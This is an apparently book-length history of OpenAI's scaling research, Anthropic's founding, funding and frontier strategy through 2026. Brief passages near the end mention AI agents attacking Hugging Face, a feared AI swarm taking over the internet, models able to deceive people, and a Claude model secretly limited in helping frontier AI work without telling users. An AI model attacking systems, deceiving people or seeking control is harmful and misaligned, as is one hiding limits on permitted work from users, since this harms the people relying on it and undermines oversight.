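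The improvement was only five per cent, but it was very regular. The trend in computing power held across eight orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of it levelling off, though they noted that it must eventually. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Before paying for a much larger model, a lab could therefore train small ones cheaply and extrapolate from the results to estimate what the larger one would achieve.

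Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use just under twice as much data. In their formula, the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of 0.73, and the amount of data with an exponent of 0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

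The scaling laws gave safety researchers and governments some warning, since they could prepare for the next model before it existed if capabilities improved on a predictable schedule. But no one could use the loss to predict at what size a model would learn to write working code or deceive a user. The laws helped capabilities more directly. Managers who had hesitated to spend millions of dollars on a single training run now had a formula to predict what they would get, and OpenAI published it for every competitor to read. Amodei provided guidance throughout the project and had a much larger model in mind.

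### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford built the first GPT model in 2018 by training a network to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The network was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had published the year before. The GPT models did not begin as safety work, but Amodei wanted a language model that people could talk to and give feedback on, one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", as he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019. He and Radford began working together, and Amodei's safety researchers helped to train larger and larger versions.

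OpenAI announced the result, GPT-2, in February 2019. It could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, and the staff worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI therefore published only a small version at first and released larger ones in stages, ending with the full model that November. It meant the staged release to give researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. The release also gave AI researchers practice at not publishing everything at once, in case they ever needed to withhold something really dangerous.

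The delay did little to keep GPT-2 out of other people's hands, because OpenAI had described its methods and one outside programmer soon used the description to train his own version. But the delay had few drawbacks and gave OpenAI time to learn how people might use the model. Some colleagues evidently found this caution tiresome, and Alexander describes Amodei as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the lab's work.

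According to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that despite these dangers, OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This would give it a lead over its competitors, he argued, and time to make its models safe. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 of the best available chips, at a time when training on a few dozen was considered large, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many researchers at OpenAI doubted that this would work, and some argued for a more gradual approach.

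The resulting model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The figures below come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes |

By the formula above, this increase in parameters alone would cut the loss by about 30%. The practical change was greater than that figure suggests, because GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples typed into it, without further training. Participants at the workshop found it remarkable that this ability came just from a larger model and more data.

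Safety staff helped create GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) credits Amodei with having "designed and led the research". Brown and Ben Mann helped build the models and the training system, Kaplan worked on the tests, and Clark helped write the paper. People from outside the safety team also contributed, and the paper's list of contributions describes Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up such models.

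People at OpenAI wanted scale not only to have a useful subject for safety research and a lead over other labs, but also because of "hardware overhang". According to this argument, if AI researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever eventually scales up can make a sudden leap, leaving society less time to adjust than steady progress would. Christiano has said that this was a fairly common motivation in OpenAI's early days and that he thinks the effect was real. One weakness of the argument is that chip production responds to demand. When a lab buys thousands of chips and shows what they can do, manufacturers make more, so there may be just as much hardware left over for the next leap.

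### Did this group set off the boom?

GPT-3 persuaded many researchers outside OpenAI that scaling language models was worthwhile. Hao writes that after OpenAI offered it to developers in June 2020, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his staff to pool their computers and train one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources but did not get them. DeepMind moved more of its effort to language models. Irving, a safety researcher, had already circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling them, which he had brought with him from OpenAI. Most executives, however, committed large sums only after ChatGPT was released.

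In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, argued that Amodei and his collaborators were "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it. He thinks they should have refused to scale the first GPT when they saw it, and looked for allies to stop anyone else from doing so. He objects to the publication of the scaling laws. He even objects to the way OpenAI promoted Olah's work, because the promotion suggested that safety research would soon catch up with models that were growing much faster. He guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

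Ellen admits that his account is one-sided, and he acknowledges the parts that Sutskever and Radford played. His figure of a few years is a guess that depends on whether another company would have scaled as soon, but the direction of the effect inside OpenAI is hard to dispute. The GPT models also helped the lab raise money. Bill Gates was the main doubter at Microsoft until OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

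The safety staff's best reply is that they could not do useful research on models too weak to show the problems they cared about. Christiano's experience supports this, because his method failed on language in 2017 and worked only after the models had improved. He also argues that researchers learn more by building a simple solution and seeing where it fails than by speculating about the failures of a system nobody has built. Researchers now study deception and other misbehaviour in real models, which was impossible with the systems of 2016.

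This justifies some scaling, but not necessarily GPT-3. Irving's team got the method working on language models in 2019, a year before GPT-3, so researchers already had plenty to study. Safety research also doesn't require a lab to have the largest model, publish its methods or sell access. The reason for moving as fast as possible was to stay ahead of competitors, and that plan depended on OpenAI keeping its models private while it made them safe. OpenAI gave up much of its lead when it published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and opened the model to developers the next month.

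In 2023 Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A comment under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently his, puts the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. He also thinks other training methods would have worked nearly as well as his. A critic in the same discussion attributed most of ChatGPT's success to learning from human feedback, and compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

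Christiano's estimate covers only his own contribution, which was smaller than Amodei's. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built large language models, since Radford had shown that they worked and Sutskever had wanted larger experiments since at least 2017. But the lab was also spending money on a robotic hand and on systems that played video games, and many of its researchers were sceptical about language. Amodei chose the size of GPT-3 and pressed for it against colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. Without him and his team, OpenAI would probably have built a model of that size later, though perhaps only months later.

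## Why did a group leave OpenAI to found Anthropic, and who paid for it?

Dario Amodei resigned from OpenAI six months after the company opened GPT-3, whose development he had led, to outside developers. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". They founded Anthropic four weeks later.

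The announcement was friendly and gave no reason for the departures. Altman thanked Amodei and said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship, and Amodei had told the staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman also wrote that the company's focus on research, especially on safety, had never been stronger, even though the vice president of safety and policy was among those leaving.

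| Founder | Last position at OpenAI | Position at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | President and chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Research engineering lead | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of public benefit |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant | Chief science officer |
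| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Researcher on the inner workings of neural networks | Head of interpretability research |

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus names these seven as founders. Some histories add Ben Mann, who had helped build GPT-3. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least eleven people had moved by May 2021. Four of the seven had co-written the scaling-laws paper, so the new company started with several of the people who best knew how to build a model like GPT-3. Paul Christiano left OpenAI within weeks of them but did not join Anthropic.

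### What the quarrel was about

Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI because they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. OpenAI declined to comment. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* cites people familiar with the matter as saying the group did not think OpenAI was focused enough on safety.

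This explanation flatters Anthropic and helps the company recruit, but other evidence partly supports it. Amodei had wanted OpenAI to hold back its largest models while it made them safe. Instead, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into its first commercial product within weeks of describing the model.

The Microsoft deal of 2019 made the disagreement worse. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that Amodei's group was shocked to learn how much access to its technology OpenAI had promised Microsoft, since the terms did not match what Altman had led them to expect. They worried that these commitments would make it very hard to keep an unsafe model off the market. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because it objected to selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. Both accounts can be true if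 the group could accept a deal but no longer believed what Altman said about it.

Amodei's private writing supports that reading. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on it for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described memos compiled by Amodei, Sutskever and other staff as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

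According to the New Yorker article, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, and named a senior executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who denied telling Altman any such thing. One person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman told the magazine that he remembered it a little differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

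His suspicion may have had some basis. The New York Times history by Metz and colleagues, citing five people, reports that Amodei's group tried to get OpenAI's board to remove Altman and left after failing. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the newspaper that the founders had made no such attempt. They would have had an easy way to approach the board, because Daniela's partner, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, was a member. No minutes are public, so it is impossible to say which account is right.

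Credit for the work seems to have mattered less, at least on the public record. OpenAI had credited Amodei for GPT-3, and in its farewell notice it described him and Sutskever as co-leaders in setting its research direction.

Distrust of Altman probably did more than concern about safety alone to determine who left and who stayed. Sutskever also feared AGI, but he stayed for more than three years after the group left. By the time he moved against Altman in 2023, he too had collected evidence of dishonesty. For Amodei's group, distrust and concern about safety were hard to separate, because a safety policy is worth little if the person in charge may not keep to it.

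None of the seven concluded that AGI shouldn't be built. In 2020 Amodei's group decided that someone other than Altman should build it first, much as Altman had earlier wanted someone other than Google to do so. They also made a new argument, that a careful lab could improve its competitors. Amodei told Time that he hoped Anthropic's example would lead other organisations to "become more like us" (quoted in Financial Express, *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender*, 2026).

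### The first $704 million

In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large funding round (Anthropic 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a main funder of the early safety groups, led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker close to effective altruism and now called Polaris Ventures.

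Reports of Anthropic's valuation in the round differ. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, citing the data company PitchBook. The gap is larger than the $124 million raised, so whether the valuation includes the new money can't fully explain it.

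It was clear to investors that Anthropic planned to build its own models, rather than be a small institute that wrote papers about other people's. Amodei said in the announcement that the research would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term.

The second round, the Series B of April 2022, was much larger. Anthropic, which had about 40 employees, raised $580 million from a group led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues and fellow effective altruists, also invested. The round was more than four times the total donations OpenAI had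 received.

Anthropic has not published how much each investor put in, but press reports give enough figures to estimate how much came from people tied to effective altruism or AI safety.

| Investor | Sum over both rounds | Tied to effective altruism or AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried, through FTX | $500 million | Yes |
| Tallinn | About $60 million | Yes |
| Moskovitz, Ellison, Singh and the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Not public | Yes |
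| Schmidt | "Tens of millions" | No |
| McClave and others | Not public | Not known |
| **All investors** | **$704 million** | |

The figures for FTX and Schmidt come from The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. The one for Tallinn is an estimate by Forbes, which CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* repeats. The sum for the two largest investors is:

$500 million + $60 million = $560 million

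$560 million ÷ $704 million = 80%

That is a minimum, because it leaves out Moskovitz and the others whose payments are not public. If Schmidt put in at least $20 million, the maximum is 97%. Even if Forbes is badly wrong about Tallinn, FTX alone accounts for 71%.

So people connected with the safety community paid for most of Anthropic's first two years. They had supplied only a small part of DeepMind's money, and Open Philanthropy's grant made up only about a fifth of the donations to OpenAI. But an investor's tie to effective altruism doesn't prove that he invested because of concern about AI risk. Bankman-Fried's philosophy was to make as much money as he could and give it away, so an investment in a promising AI company would have suited him whatever he thought about AI risk.

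Somebody else would very probably have paid for the first round. Schmidt was willing to invest for ordinary reasons, and Microsoft had already put $1 billion into a lab where this team did much of the important work. The money from the second round would have been much harder to replace. Anthropic had no product, ChatGPT was still seven months away, and FTX accepted non-voting shares. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would most likely have been a smaller lab in 2022, or would have had to start selling a product, or sell a large stake to a technology company, sooner than it did.

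### Google, Amazon and the FTX shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud. His company's shares in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to raise money for the exchange's customers. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, puts the holding at roughly 8% of Anthropic. In 2024 the estate sold shares to institutional buyers for $884 million. This was a good return on a 2022 investment, but the buyers did far better because Anthropic's value rose many times over in the next two years. The shares had no votes, so the sale did not change who controlled Anthropic.

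By then Anthropic had richer backers.

| Date | Sum | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $300 million | Google |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital, with Google and others |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |
| November 2024 | $4 billion more | Amazon |

Semafor reported the first of these investments, and Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) covers the rest. Amazon's first commitment was more than five times what Anthropic had raised in 2021 and 2022. In late 2025 Microsoft promised $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. According to Nolan (2026), Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $30 billion of it depending on milestones. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Founders Fund, the firm that gave DeepMind its start, is also an investor in Anthropic.

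Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The first two rounds raised $704 million, only 0.5% of that total, but this money was much more important than its share suggests because the company had no revenue at the time.

The new investors wanted different things from the old ones. Amazon and Google sell computing power, and Anthropic buys enormous amounts of it from both. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that after the share sale Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. But Anthropic still has to take their wishes seriously, because it cannot train its next model without them, and it has to sell enough to pay them.

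Google's investment also complicates the simplest account of the founders' departure, that they left OpenAI over safety. Within about two years of leaving, they were taking money from the company that OpenAI was meant to beat.

### Why Tallinn invested in companies he feared

Tallinn traces his concern to a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a restaurant by San Francisco airport in March 2009. He met many people in AI, including Amodei, through Yudkowsky's institute. He later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met its staff regularly, but never put money into it. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately.

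In April 2023 he told Semafor that he invests in such companies to "displace money that doesn't care." A start-up will take money from somebody, and an investor who is worried about extinction is less likely to push it to hurry. He has also told Äripäev that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. People familiar with the Anthropic investment told CNBC that he did not expect it to be profitable.

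The argument works only if Tallinn's money replaces someone else's and he can influence what the company does once he has invested. If the company raises his money on top of what others invest, he has only made it bigger. At Anthropic, Tallinn tried to gain influence by arguing for a board seat for Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, who was by then at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn did not take a seat himself. He said he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

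The first condition may have held for a while, since a funding round has a limited size, but it could not hold once Anthropic needed billions. The company then took money from investors whether or not they cared about AI risk, and no private fortune could have displaced Amazon's and Google's money. Tallinn told Äripäev that several later rounds had diluted his stake considerably, and Forbes now puts it at 1.15%.

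Tallinn had doubts from the beginning. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor. "On the other hand, this is proliferation." He meant that another strong lab would increase competition and speed everyone up. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause, and was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had backed did not. Jack Clark replied that Anthropic has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and credited it with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power labs may use to train a model.

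He has not renounced the investment. In September 2026, ERR News' *WSJ* reported that, according to friends and colleagues, he thinks a less careful investor might have taken his place and that he can use the returns to fund safety nonprofits. At the price Anthropic sold its shares for in November 2026, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he invested, though he has to wait several months before he can sell any of it.

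This second defence is stronger than the first. But the stake is worth so much because Anthropic built powerful AI quickly, so the money for safety research is arriving when little time may be left to do it. His sincerity is easier to defend than his strategy, because he publicly asked for a cap on computing power and a six-month pause, either of which would probably have lowered the value of his own shares.

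### How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

Anthropic's two largest early investors were effective altruists. NDTV Profit reports that one of them, Moskovitz, invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement lists him by name. The personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed when it funded OpenAI also linked it to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who had shared a house with Dario Amodei, married Daniela Amodei and later went to work at Anthropic. Christiano, another of the housemates, later became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

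None of this was secret, and some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field. But it meant that the most important donor in AI safety was poorly placed to judge Anthropic independently.

Anthropic's leaders describe the relationship with effective altruism as more distant. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist, although some of the movement's ideas appealed to him. He said this after the fall of FTX had made the label an embarrassment, though he may never have liked it. The label has since become a political liability as well. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

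The founders' plans for their money look rather like effective altruism under another name. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held about 240 million shares before the sale, worth about $20 billion at the issue price. If all seven keep the pledge, they will give away about $110 billion. Even a small part of that would be far more than safety groups have ever had to spend. Many of the people best qualified to judge whether Anthropic has made the world safer may then depend on its shares for their salaries.

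## Did Anthropic keep from pushing the frontier forward?

Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world. Its public statements were much milder than the commitment Moskovitz remembers, so it is unclear whether the company broke a promise.

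### What Anthropic said in public

A lab can push the frontier forward by publishing methods that others can copy, by releasing a model better than any already available, or by training such a model without releasing it. In an early podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations. He wanted it to do safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

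Anthropic's fullest statement on this is *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The policy was fairly clear about publishing methods and vaguer about showing what its models could do, and it did not include a promise to stay behind other labs.

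In the same document, Anthropic argued for staying close to the frontier. It expected many of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It said researchers also needed to see how those methods changed as models grew, and that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it. The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It gave no rule for deciding how close to the frontier to stay.

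### What people say they heard in private

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke with Amodei in late October 2022 and remembers a more specific policy. Anthropic would train and study models at or beyond the frontier but offer the public only second-best ones. It would wait for a competitor to release something better before catching up. Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who invested in 2022, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz.

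Anthropic's employees have denied that there was a firm commitment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, wrote in March 2024 that he had never understood the strategy that way, even before he joined. He said the company thought carefully about when to release models and tried to advance capabilities in order to do safety work. Other employees have reportedly said that staying behind the frontier was a priority for a time, but never an explicit policy.

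In a pitch to investors that leaked in 2023, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern pointed out that this doesn't strictly contradict what he had heard, because a lab can train the best model without selling it. A newcomer would then have to spend billions knowing that the leaders could release something better at any time. But investors seem unlikely to put billions into a company that plans never to sell a better product than its main rival.

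Amodei probably described accurately what Anthropic was doing in 2022, his listeners took it for a lasting promise, and he did not correct them when the plan changed. He may instead have told each audience what it hoped to hear, and nothing on the public record rules that out. Either way, the misunderstanding helped Anthropic, because engineers who worried about AI were more willing to work for a lab they thought wasn't racing.

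### The model Anthropic held back

The best evidence that Anthropic once practised restraint is how it handled its first Claude model, which it trained in the spring of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reports that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. That summer he decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

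Amodei repeated the story on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV reported that he said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

When Anthropic held back its chatbot in the summer of 2022, nobody knew that a chatbot would attract so many users so quickly. Anthropic had also raised $580 million that April, so it could afford to wait. Still, Amodei knew that he might be giving up fame and a great deal of money, and few start-ups of about 50 people would have done the same.

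His decision to hold back Anthropic's chatbot delayed a race by a few months at most, because one began anyway when OpenAI released its own. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, but he added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. One LessWrong reader noted that this seemed to mean Claude was still ahead of publicly available models. But GPT-4 came out the same month, and Claude 2, released later that year, was weaker than GPT-4. Until early 2024, Anthropic's releases roughly fitted the policy that Gwern and Moskovitz remembered.

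### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said it set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". The company also said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. Many people in the AI safety community were surprised, and some felt deceived.

They first argued about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier at all. Anthropic mainly compared Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI had since improved GPT-4, and the newer version beat Opus on every test for which both had scores, as Anthropic partly acknowledged in a footnote. The main test without a score for the newer GPT-4 was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Opus got about half of them right, while people with doctorates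 in the relevant field get 65% to 75%.

Users' experience was mixed too. One reader had written that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After trying it for a day, the reader found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning and decided that it advanced the frontier at least a little. However, on a set of 267 word puzzles, Claude 3 Opus scored 27.3 and the newer GPT-4 scored 31.0. Perrigo's description of Claude 3 as the most capable public system of its time "by some measures" seems fair.

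A critic on LessWrong argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 was better than its rivals. If it was not, the announcement was misleading, and if it was, Anthropic had done what it had led people to think it would not do. The announcement also mattered for the race, because a competitor that loses its claim to the best model, even narrowly, has a reason to release its next one sooner.

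The 2024 LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release by arguing that several labs of similar strength divide the available investment and keep any one of them from gaining a monopoly. This argument works if total investment is roughly fixed, but investment was growing fast, partly because investors could see several companies making progress.

Hubinger argued in Anthropic's defence that it had already adopted a different rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, and promised safeguards to match each level. Anthropic could build and release models of any power as long as it had the matching safeguards in place. This is arguably a better rule than staying second, which would let Anthropic release a dangerous model as soon as a competitor had released one. But people who had relied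 on the earlier understanding had to work out for themselves that it no longer applied.

### At the front in 2026

The answer is much less debatable now. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic representative said in June 2026 that "we are pushing the frontier in a safe manner". That September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race.

In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He offered this as proof of restraint, and four months is a long delay in this industry, but his claim also implies that Anthropic was several months ahead. The order of the leading models also changes quickly. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, which it released on 18 November, ranks first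 on one index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic has also tried to stop its models from speeding up other labs. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier AI without showing users the limits. According to Fortune, the company defended this as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", but later apologised and decided to make the limits visible. Meanwhile, Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own systems. The restriction may have slightly slowed AI progress elsewhere, but it also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

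### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders now justify being at the frontier with a theory they call the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways it is supposed to work: other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes; good practices attract good recruits, so competitors have to match them; and public analysis of the risks helps governments oversee the industry.

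His main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

The theory is an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. A lab that skips tests can release its model sooner, whatever its rivals do, and if every lab reasons this way they all skip tests. Amodei wants customers and job applicants to reward careful labs, so that a lab no longer gains by skipping tests.

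Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he says that a company that is behind can still raise them to some extent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that a lab that can improve its rivals from second place has less need to compete for first, and that a higher safety standard is a poor trade if it is still far too low.

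The theory predicts that rivals will copy what Anthropic does, so its record can be checked.

Anthropic gave up more by holding back a finished model than through any of its other practices, but competitors did not adopt the practice in 2022. Competitors follow an example only if they know about it and lose something by ignoring it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT months before Anthropic explained its decision in *Core views on AI safety*, and gained enormously from the launch.

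The scaling policy did much better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both released similar policies by mid-2024, less than a year after Anthropic's. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach suggests that large labs under the same regulatory pressures may have developed them in parallel, which makes the claim of influence hard to disprove. The timing supports Amodei's claim but doesn't prove it.

But Anthropic didn't keep to all of its policy. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had also removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. The policy was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it, so competitors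 could easily copy it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had warned Perrigo in 2024 that the process could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he described Anthropic's first four years as almost a "side-by-side experiment" with OpenAI, and pointed to Anthropic's early investment in this research. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found millions of combinations of artificial neurons, each representing a concept, in a version of Claude, and changed the model's behaviour by switching them on and off. But Chris Olah had been doing such research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so interpretability is weak evidence that rivals learned the practice from Anthropic.

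### "We must slow the pace"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company should give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
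3. Democratic governments should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, in a form that each side can verify.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also wanted America to keep its lead over China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

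Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

Amodei also argues that slowing down made "little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He writes that researchers would not have known what to do with the time, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show these problems, and he believes labs could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or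 two and used it for alignment.

His argument about research is consistent with *Core views on AI safety*, but it addresses only part of what a pause could have achieved. He now says society needs time for public debate, which was just as true in 2023, when legislators had hardly begun to address AI. Waiting until models are dangerous enough to study also means trying to slow down when the companies have the most money at stake. Shane Legg's 2009 proposal to concentrate on safety once a team was close to success had the same weakness.

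Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the other laboratory heads, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, all supported the proposal. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

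The first step has progressed the most. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, began assessing Anthropic in the autumn. In November it published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The White House recommended similar evaluation in an accord with the industry. OpenAI's quick promise to follow is the best recent evidence for a race to the top, though letting inspectors in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than training its models more slowly.

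On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the sequel. He asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety work. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

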